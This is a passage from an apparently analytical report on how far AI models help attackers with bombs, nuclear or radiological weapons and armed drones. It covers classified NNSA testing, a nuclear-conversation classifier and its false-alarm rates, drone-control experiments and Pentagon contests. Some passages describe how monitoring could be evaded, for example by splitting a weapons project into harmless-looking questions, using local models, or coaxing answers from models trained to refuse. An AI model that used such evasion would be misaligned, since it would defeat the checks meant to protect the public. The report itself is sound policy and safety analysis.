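Models seem most likely to matter in troubleshooting. People can't ask a manual what went wrong, and Brobst lists technical incompetence among the major causes of failed terrorist attacks. The Cambridge biology trial also supports this view, since bad advice caused some of the novices' failures. Nobody has published a comparable trial for explosives, and a safe trial of the whole task is hard to imagine. Researchers might be able to use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did with their virus.

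**Acquisition.** Park had spent years stockpiling the precursor, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). A chatbot can suggest suppliers or ways to stay anonymous, though it can't ship chemicals. Livelsberger wanted similar information about his phone. Hersman and Nelson worry about this kind of help, especially with getting around export controls. Purchases also give the police a chance to intervene, but they missed it in Palm Springs, where the FBI said no agency had really been tracking either man.

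There is no sign that a chatbot gave Bartkus or Livelsberger his motive in the 2025 cases. Bartkus had an ideology and a friend who shared it, and the FBI pointed to likely post-traumatic stress and personal grievances in Livelsberger's case. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Livelsberger warnings, but they did not stop him.

AI probably provides little uplift for simple devices when the information is already public, because there are few technical problems to solve and the attacker mostly needs materials and resolve. This argument is weak for large or complicated devices, and neither claim is based on measurements.

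### Death tolls and the severity bars

The only people who died in the two 2025 attacks were the bombers. The Oklahoma City bombing, which the Los Angeles Times describes as the deadliest act of homegrown terrorism in American history, killed more than three times the 50-person threshold in OpenAI's governance framework. That is still far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework, since it would take about 12 attacks of that size to kill 2,000 people.

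Death tolls can understate how capable bombers were. Two private individuals put together the bomb used against a clinic in Palm Springs. It spread debris across 250 yards, and an FBI official called the site "probably the largest bombing scene that we've had in Southern California". The clinic was closed that day, but the same bomb in a crowded building might have killed dozens.

Past deaths do not justify the frameworks' choice of weapons either. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and Brobst notes that bombs have often killed more than the worst chemical terrorist attack, while nobody has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear one. Developers can answer that the frameworks are about what a better model would make possible. The damage from an explosion depends heavily on how much material the bomber can gather and move, and good advice changes that only up to a point, whereas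 a pathogen has no such limit because it spreads by itself.

That answer is strong, and Brobst's scenario fits it. He fears that AI could make attacks like the Boston bombing as effective as the Oklahoma City bombing. That would multiply the deaths per attack by more than 30, but each attack would still fall below the Preparedness Framework's threshold. His case therefore has to rest on total deaths across all attacks. He writes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, a model that made terrorists 10% deadlier would add at least 200 deaths a year. Nobody knows whether 10% is close to the true effect. Someone who thinks it is closer to 0.1% has a fairly good case for leaving explosives out of a framework.

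In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects AI, together with better robotics and sensors, to let ever-smaller groups use violence more effectively and from a distance. If that happens, the number of attacks may matter more over time than the size of the largest one.

### Explosives as early warning

Even people concerned only with pandemics have a reason to monitor the use of AI for explosives. Hersman and Nelson write that a person who explores AI for a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack ...". Safety systems that react only to the worst requests would miss this earlier activity.

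The early-warning argument is hard to reconcile with Hersman and Nelson's claim, in the same essay, that explosives, chemical weapons and pandemic viruses each need their own tests because each requires different technical steps. If the steps differ that much, practice with a bomb teaches an attacker little about a virus. The intention to kill could carry over, and perhaps some skill at getting answers from a model trained to refuse, but a company can see both in an account's activity. The early-warning argument therefore supports monitoring users for explosives requests much better than it supports an uplift threshold for explosives.

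History also gives some reason for doubt. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that officials after 9/11 might have been more skeptical about a large al-Qaeda attack with such weapons if they had known the record of non-state groups that tried to use them. If very few terrorists ever attempt biological attacks, then almost everyone who asks about bombs is not a future bioterrorist, even if every bioterrorist starts with bombs. A system that flagged questions about bombs to find future bioterrorists would mostly flag curious teenagers, novelists and ordinary would-be bombers. Some bombers also die in their first attack, as Livelsberger and Bartkus did, so the attack can't be practice for a later one.

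Finding ordinary would-be bombers is worthwhile in itself, though, and the two cases support this. Livelsberger asked his questions five days before the explosion, and Bartkus did his research almost four months before his. The authorities were not tracking either man, so the chat records may have been among the few early traces of either plan that any institution held. Those records were evidence of the bombings themselves, so their value as a warning did not depend on a theory about what might come next. Brobst wants developers to work with law enforcement and intelligence agencies to identify such accounts, even where a conversation does not immediately break the terms of use. Hersman and Nelson would go further and give the same security-cleared staff access to both company data and classified intelligence.

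Spotting such conversations in advance is harder than it looks in hindsight. Investigators read them knowing what happened next, while a developer would have to pick them out from a very large number of harmless questions about fireworks and chemicals. Each false alarm could send police to an innocent person's home, and nobody appears to have published how many false alarms there would be for each real plot. The method also cannot detect someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because the developer never sees the conversation.

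## Nuclear and radiological weapons and classified testing

To measure uplift for homemade bombs, a developer could hire retired bomb technicians to grade a model's answers. It can't do the same for nuclear weapons, because most people who know the right answers have worked for a few governments, and the law forbids them to share much of what they know.

Grades and questions can be as sensitive as the answer key. If a model gives ten different answers to a question about weapon design and only one is correct, someone who can't tell which one has learned little. An expert who marks the correct one gives away the secret, so a company can't simply send transcripts to a weapons laboratory and ask for a score. The questions are sensitive because a good test concentrates on the problems that delay real weapons programmes, and a list of those problems would help a new programme decide where to put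 its effort.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person never saw a classified document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), applies this doctrine to language models. It cites the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A developer that tested its own model intensively on weapon design could, at least in theory, produce text that its staff could not legally share.

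Governments get around this with classified evaluations, tests that they run or help to run and whose questions, results or both are secret. Officials put a copy of the model on a classified network, where people with security clearances write the questions, read the answers and decide what the company may learn.

### Two weapons with different barriers

Frameworks usually list nuclear and radiological weapons together, but an attacker faces different obstacles with each. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the fissile materials, and making either takes large industrial plants. Turning the material into a weapon also takes expertise. A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, combines conventional explosives with radioactive material, as Salem (2025) explains in *NNSA teams up with AI company*. It involves no nuclear explosion, so its builder needs no fissile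 material and much less expertise. Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources every day.

The likely harm is also much smaller. A dirty bomb would probably kill few people beyond those killed by the explosion itself, though contamination could close part of a city and be very expensive to clean up.

Even perfect advice on nuclear weapon design is useless to someone without fissile material. A model has less expertise to supply for a dirty bomb, but building one involves no obstacle comparable to uranium enrichment. This fits the study by Gupta and colleagues, which confirmed uplift only in the radiological domain.

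### From a Top Secret network to a classifier

The best-documented classified evaluation began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile, started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The testers probed the model for weaknesses by trying to get its help with nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and include a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NNSA official Wendin Smith spoke of outputs that might pose "nuclear or radiological risks", so the tests may also have covered dirty bombs.

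After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, or signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to have it. Anthropic can learn from the list what to look for in a conversation but not, at least directly, how well Claude had answered the testers.

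Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that works much like an email spam filter. Testing it was difficult because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they used synthetic data. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more than 300 new ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels, and the two repeated the cycle to improve precision.

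The classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it in August 2025. The company offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

Salem's account suggests that the classifier would block information useful for a dirty bomb. Anthropic describes it as flagging conversations rather than blocking them and mentions only nuclear weapons, so it is unclear whether the classifier covers radiological devices.

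### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic reported three figures from the synthetic test. The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, it flagged none of the harmless prompts, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic did not say how many prompts were worrying, but the three figures are enough to work it out. All the errors were misses, so the overall error rate equals the share of worrying prompts multiplied by the miss rate:

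3.8% = share of worrying prompts × 5.2%

The share is therefore about 73%. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worrying prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Zero false alarms in 81 attempts is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. The result may also overstate the classifier's accuracy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it, and the company does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts.

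The bigger problem is that real traffic looks nothing like the test. Suppose that one conversation in a million is worrying, a number invented for illustration. The share of flagged conversations that are real cases is then

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of all conversations that are worrying, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Among 100 million conversations there would be 100 worrying ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on *f*:

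| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6% | 3,600,000 | 95 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 95 | 1 in 2 |

The synthetic test results are consistent with every row. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between them either, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.9999% accurate on this traffic.

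To show with reasonable confidence that the false-positive rate is below one in a million, a tester would need to run about three million harmless conversations through the classifier without a false alarm. That is too many test prompts to write, but real traffic supplies enough conversations, and nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic presumably knows what share of its traffic the classifier flags, which would be enough to put a ceiling on the false-positive rate, but it does not seem to have published that figure.

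Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Such errors probably come in bursts, because many people ask about the same event at once. Anthropic says a second tool, which summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these conversations as harmless. If a second step like this removed 99% of the false alarms and kept every real case, the 0.1% row would improve from 1 real case in 1,060 flags to about 1 in 12, which human reviewers could handle.

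There is less evidence about how often the classifier misses worrying conversations. It flagged the prompts that Anthropic's red-teamers sent to Claude. The red-teamers did not know that it was running, which strengthens the test, but they made their prompts deliberately worrying. Someone with a real project might split it into questions that each look like engineering homework. The classifier also monitors only part of the traffic. If that part were 10%, it would catch nine or ten of the 100 worrying conversations, although a person's risk of detection would grow with each conversation.

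### What the secrecy hides

The partnership has disclosed that a safeguard exists and roughly how it performed on a few hundred invented prompts. Anthropic withheld the pilot's findings because of their sensitivity, so the public does not know how much Claude helped the NNSA's testers, which is what an uplift evaluation is supposed to measure.

The classifier's existence is only weak evidence about those findings. A company would want one after alarming results, but might also build one as an inexpensive precaution after reassuring results. Anthropic kept releasing more capable models during and after the pilot, so presumably the NNSA did not report anything the company considered disqualifying. It is hard to infer much more, and the models named in the pilot date from 2024.

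Outside review may not fill the gap. Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to disclose when it has redacted a public Risk Report, and promises external reviewers a version with only the redactions that legal prohibitions or Anthropic's legal rights require. Reviewers without a clearance could not legally see classified nuclear findings, so their version would omit them.

The NNSA could instead publish a coarse verdict, such as whether a model gives a novice more help than the open literature does. This would reveal almost nothing about weapon design. A "yes" would alert people who want to misuse the model, but developers already accept that risk when they announce that a model may have crossed a biological threshold.

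The partnership may not have lasted. In early 2026, after a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology. The result of that review does not appear to be public. Anthropic can keep running the classifier by itself, but the indicators will gradually go out of date without new red-teaming.

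### Is fissile material the real barrier?

Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, has a background in nuclear safety. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

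Phillips's paper design is the obvious counterexample, since he used public sources to produce something that the government thought worth classifying. A model trained on the same sources might do the same. But nobody built his design, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Sceptics can also argue that if an undergraduate could get that far with a library in 1976, a model that gets equally far today provides little uplift.

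A separate objection is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon has always been fissile material, not information. No terrorist group has built one in the half century since Phillips, and the lack of fissile material is the most natural explanation. A chatbot cannot enrich uranium, and governments already guard such material. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) notes that international safeguards are meant to detect the misuse of nuclear material or technology early.

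This is a strong argument, but it shows that the risk is small rather than zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting enough fissile material, and that a model raises its chance of then building a working weapon from 20% to 60%. The model raises the overall chance of a nuclear explosion by 1 in 25,000. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the model adds four expected deaths for each group that tries. If the chance of getting the material were 1 in 10 million instead, the model would add 0.004 expected deaths per group.

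The argument also depends on who the attacker is. The sceptics are probably right about lone individuals and small groups, but their argument is weaker for a state that is partway to a weapon. For a state that has uranium, engineers and money, producing fissile material is an engineering problem, and models are increasingly useful for engineering. A model might also help a buyer get around export controls, as Hersman and Nelson fear for weapons in general.

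A classifier on Claude's traffic does little to stop such a state, which has good reason to run a downloaded model instead of using a monitored commercial account. An uplift evaluation would still be useful, because governments could use it to estimate how much models of a given strength might speed up a rival's programme.

### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic's former threshold for state weapons programmes dated only from March 2025. The table compares it, and the lower threshold that Anthropic restated when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, with the closest equivalents in the current policy:

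| | 2025 thresholds | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower: user | People with basic STEM backgrounds | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Lower: weapons | All CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Higher: user | Moderately resourced state programmes | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
| Higher: weapons | All CBRN weapons | New chemical and biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19 |

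Adding the word "nuclear" to the higher threshold would not restore the old threshold. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which is tiny compared with a state nuclear programme.

Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without recording the change in the changelog. It most likely did so in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. One reasonable explanation is that the NNSA can judge nuclear risk far better than Anthropic, so a company threshold added little. But that division of labour works only while the NNSA is testing Claude, and by 6 March the Energy Department was reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology.

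OpenAI cites secrecy as its reason for treating nuclear weapons as a research topic instead of setting a threshold. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon have thresholds, but they would presumably need government help to know whether a model had crossed one. Their thresholds are still somewhat useful, because they oblige the companies to ask for that help.

### Government testing in 2026

Classified testing was supposed to become routine. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. That October, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

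The newest federal programme concerns hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced AI cyber capabilities", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says that the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, administers the benchmark. Developers may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but the order does not require it.

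The scheme covers models because of their cyber ability, so a model that was excellent at weapons physics but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both, however. There is no public evidence that officials use their early access to ask nuclear questions.

The details are secret too. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the scheme but had not said how they would evaluate models. That month, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that by September the White House had finished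 the framework but not released it, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

When results do become public, they can be hard to interpret. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and he attributed the claim to the head of the NSA. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, a syndicated Associated Press report carried by NDTV, cites an anonymous official who said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

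## Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Researchers at universities and companies can test how well a language model flies a drone without a classified network. They use aircraft that anyone can buy, and they publish the results. The public evidence is therefore better for drones than for explosives or nuclear weapons, but almost all of it concerns flying, and none of the experiments described here involved a weapon.

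### Degrees of autonomy

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States has given the United Nations a similar definition. Critics call that definition too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It also seems to fit Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the late 1980s that seeks out radars.

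Armed drones differ in how much they leave to the operator:

| Mode | What the person does | What the software does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote control | Flies and aims the drone | Keeps it stable |
| Terminal guidance | Chooses the target | Steers the final approach |
| Supervised autonomy | Watches, and can stop an attack | Finds and attacks targets |
| Full autonomy | Switches the weapon on | Finds and attacks targets |

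The definition covers the last two rows, because an operator who can stop an attack doesn't have to do anything for it to go ahead. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. Swarming has no row of its own because a person might approve every target a swarm attacks or none of them.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a single loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air and then crashes into its target, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks during a mission. Russia's Lancet can reportedly choose targets autonomously, but no one can tell from the wreckage alone whether it did. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore regulate systems by their behaviour, with extra oversight for any that depend on machine learning and help decide on the use of force. This would include software that only advises on targets.

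### Small models do most of the flying

The software that recognises and tracks vehicles on today's battlefield drones is usually a small model trained for that one job. Weight and energy limit how much computing a small aircraft can do on board, as Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) note in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. A frontier model could run in a data centre and send its instructions by radio, but an enemy can jam the radio, and every decision takes time.

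*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay by having ten models fly a simulated drone to targets such as a white car. At each step, the model received the camera image and chose to move, turn, think or declare that it had arrived. An attempt succeeded only if the model declared arrival near a visible target. The last column of the table is calculated from the measured delays.

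| Model | Successful attempts | Seconds per decision | Distance a car at 36 km/h covers meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 3.5 | 35 m |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 58% | 2.0 | 20 m |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 1.4 | 14 m |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 2.9 | 29 m |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, tuned for drones | 31% | 0.6 | 6 m |

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 87.5% of the targets that were visible and stationary, but only 47.5% of those that started out of view and moved. GPT-5, which is faster, reached 65% of the moving targets. Cosmos3-Edge-2B, a tiny model by current standards, never succeeded until Park and colleagues trained it on drone data. It then did worse than the frontier models in simulation but better on a real drone, where delays matter more.

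Someone who wanted a self-steering drone would therefore probably do better with a small specialised model than with a chatbot. Frontier safety frameworks don't apply to such models, but they could still address whether a frontier model helps people build one.

### Where a frontier model could add something

*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025) surveys what language models do in drone work. The most common tasks were planning for a single drone (39%), generating commands (36%) and interpreting a user's orders (34%), with some overlap. These tasks don't involve steering the drone directly, so a delay of a few seconds is easier to tolerate.

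Models can also write drone software. For *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025), Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI write all the code for a drone control station, the program that shows a pilot where the drone is and directs it. This took about two weeks of human time, while three generations of students had worked on earlier, hand-written versions. Burke thought that the models of summer 2025 could not write an autopilot, which runs to about a million lines. That limit has probably loosened, but it matters little for misuse because good autopilots are already free. Control stations are free too, so the AI saved Burke a lot of work without giving him much that a hobbyist couldn't download. The uplift is therefore larger for unusual software that nobody has published.

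Language models are already good at turning orders in plain language into short drone flights. Ramos Silva and Burke connected eleven models to a common drone interface, and eight of them completed at least 90% of six simulated flying missions. Models from five companies then flew a new mission on real aircraft and succeeded in all ten attempts. They did worse on long missions: when a model supervised a 37.8-minute flight that a simple script could complete, six of nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute the trouble with multi-step missions largely to their own design, which kept the plan only in the model's working memory, and some failures to their tools. Better engineering could probably solve much of this problem.

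Downloadable models have been weaker. Lim and Khor (2025), in *Taking Flight with Dialogue*, ran small models locally. Three of the four model families always produced valid flight commands, but a valid command can still send the drone to the wrong place, and the best combination completed only 40% of missions.

Frontier models have the clearest advantage when commanding several drones. In tests by Park and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50% of attempts when it flew four drones itself and 93% when it gave orders to four other models that each flew one. The hardest task was to read numbers on three signs, add them up and send a drone down the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and no other commander succeeded in more than four. The samples are small, but general reasoning seems to help here in a way it doesn't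 with chasing a car.

Models might also help people adapt hardware, and refusals are an imperfect safeguard against that. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a user who wants more range and payload for a drone and says it will carry medicine to remote villages. The same changes would help an attacker, and the engineering is in university textbooks. A model cannot check the user's story. It can suggest a design better suited to disaster relief, but an honest user would then get a less capable drone.

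### Project Fetch

The closest thing to a controlled test of this kind of help was an experiment Anthropic ran in August 2025. It randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own skills. Both had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without human steering.

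Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, while the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest method and got stuck until the organisers offered a hint. That team was faster at some later steps, including writing its control program, but its program was harder to use. Neither team's robot fetched the ball autonomously.

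The experiment is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The eight participants worked together in two teams, so their results were not independent. If one of them was much better at this work, that person had a 50% chance of being on the team with Claude. The participants also used Claude every day, so those who lost it may have been unusually disoriented, and Anthropic expects a narrower gap among people less familiar with AI. The hint, however, helped the team without Claude and so would have narrowed the gap.

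In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming tasks alone, while a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
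| Fetched the ball autonomously | No | No | No |

In under a year, Claude became able to do alone, in minutes, the part of the job where it had helped most. Opus 4.7 still couldn't control the ball precisely enough to bring it back, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that brought it back. The tests left out low-level control, such as working out how the motors should move.

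Although this experiment used a robot dog, much of the work of adapting a commercial drone is also getting unfamiliar hardware and software to communicate. In both this experiment and that of Park and colleagues, the general model was good at setting up and directing the machine but poor at correcting its movements quickly. Someone could use a frontier model for setup and a small model for steering, but neither experiment tested that combination.

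### The Pentagon's drone-swarm competition

The US military wants to use general-purpose AI to command fleets of autonomous vehicles. On 13 January 2026 it announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the interface will directly affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of these systems. The director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a sponsor of the challenge, said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

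Later stages of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026). TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports that true swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

Most of what is known about what the AI companies agreed to do comes from Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets have reprinted or summarised its reporting. Two of OpenAI's defence partners included its open model, which anyone can download, in successful bids, but OpenAI did not submit its own. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.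 According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are reportedly working together on the entire project, but Reuters could not verify that they were taking part.

Two other developers set different limits. Anthropic, which refuses to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, offered to have it translate orders and coordinate the fleet, without autonomous targeting and with a human able to stop the system. NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* reports that the Pentagon did not select its bid. Google's bid succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

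Translation can involve judgement, so OpenAI's limit is less clear than it sounds. In one sample order from the Pentagon's guidance, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the vehicles must hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Some part of the system has to determine what counts as a threat. If the model passes the phrase on and other software makes that determination, the model stays within OpenAI's limit, but if it turns the phrase into a list of things to react to, it has helped define the targets.

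The document Bloomberg saw placed OpenAI's software within the "Orchestrator", between the human and the machines, but that doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI said it would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies. That is hard when partners can run the model on their own computers, because OpenAI would have to rely on contracts and on what the partners told it.

The contest was supposed to last six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon said only that it would publish the results when the challenge ended. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether language models do this job well enough to matter in battle.

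### States, small groups and the scale of harm

A state can buy almost everything a drone attack requires. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The Pentagon also ran a separate contest for warheads, which drew 17 vendors. One winner's founder said that without a warhead an attack drone is "just a flying object" (Military Times, *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, 2026). For a state, a frontier model mainly offers faster development and fewer operators per drone.

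A small group has fewer people and less money, and it faces the same problems with explosives as bombers do. But commercial drones have spread to such groups without much help from language models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites work on drone use by drug cartels and the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, and names AI-coordinated swarms developed in Ukraine as the most likely next step. It calls the evidence for such transfers strong but the projection to AI capabilities "inferential", which seems right.

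Ukraine's strike on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows what skilled operators can do with conventional drones. Ukraine said it smuggled 117 small drones into Russia by truck, hit 41 aircraft and caused about $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that about half as many aircraft were hit, and Russia reported no deaths.

Even by Ukraine's figures, the strike falls well short of the severity thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Model Forum's report. If the same number of drones had attacked people, each would have had to kill about 17 on average to cause 2,000 deaths, roughly the Preparedness Framework's threshold. Reaching the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's governance framework would have taken fewer than one death for every two drones, so a large drone attack could exceed it.

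Death tolls and financial losses may not capture the worst danger. Some of the aircraft belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, and an attack on such forces could lead to escalation. Anthropic's concern with the destabilisation of global systems could cover that risk, but the risk arose from the choice of target and a state's role in the attack, neither of which a better drone would have changed.

Software was probably a small part of the difficulty. Ukraine had to get drones and explosives across a hostile border, keep the plan secret and know where the aircraft stood. By its own account, pilots flew the drones remotely with some help from AI. Planning took about 18 months. Suppose that software made up a share *s* of the work, that a model made this part ten times faster, and that every task had to wait for the one before it. The whole operation would then have taken

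18 × (1 − 0.9*s*) months

If *s* was 10%, the model would have saved less than two months, and if *s* was 50%, about eight months. Since some people can write software while others arrange trucks, the real saving might have been zero.

The argument is weaker for a group that has drones and explosives but few pilots, because the shortage of pilots is the one barrier in this list that better software removes directly. If one person could direct 20 drones, a cell of three could attempt what now takes 60 trained people. The group would still need 60 drones and 60 warheads, however, and ordinary swarm software could direct the drones without a frontier model.

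### What an uplift test would measure

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated questions, expert red-teaming and uplift trials as the main ways to test for misuse. Each would work for drones, but an uplift trial would be most informative about small groups.

A useful trial would give novices harmless versions of the steps where software might hold them back. They might connect to an unfamiliar drone, fly it to a marker in an enclosed hall, recover from a fault, and then direct several drones at once. Researchers would record whether they succeeded, how long they took and how many drones one person could manage. The control group should have free autopilots, hobbyist forums and existing swarm software, so that the trial measures what the model adds to publicly available resources. In light of Project Fetch, the trial should also test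 the model working alone.

The trial would have to be much bigger than Project Fetch. If half the participants would succeed without a model and three quarters with one, researchers would need nearly 60 people in each group, working separately, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Drones also crash and break, and a result for one type may not hold for another. Simulators are cheaper, and Park and colleagues found that simulated results broadly carried over to real drones. However, their tuned model's success in real flight shows that the ranking can change between simulation and real flight.

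Safety and export rules make the weapon-specific steps even harder to test. A company can't ask volunteers to arm a drone, and practising attacks on realistic targets could teach them something dangerous. US export rules restrict technical data on military drones, and sharing such data with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. This is an obstacle for developers with international staff. A trial with civilian drones would avoid most of these problems and could show whether a model lets one novice do the work of several pilots, but a government laboratory would have to test whether the model also helps with the weapon-specific steps.

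## Targeting and military decision support

Armed forces increasingly use targeting support, which is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. Because a person approves each strike, this software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

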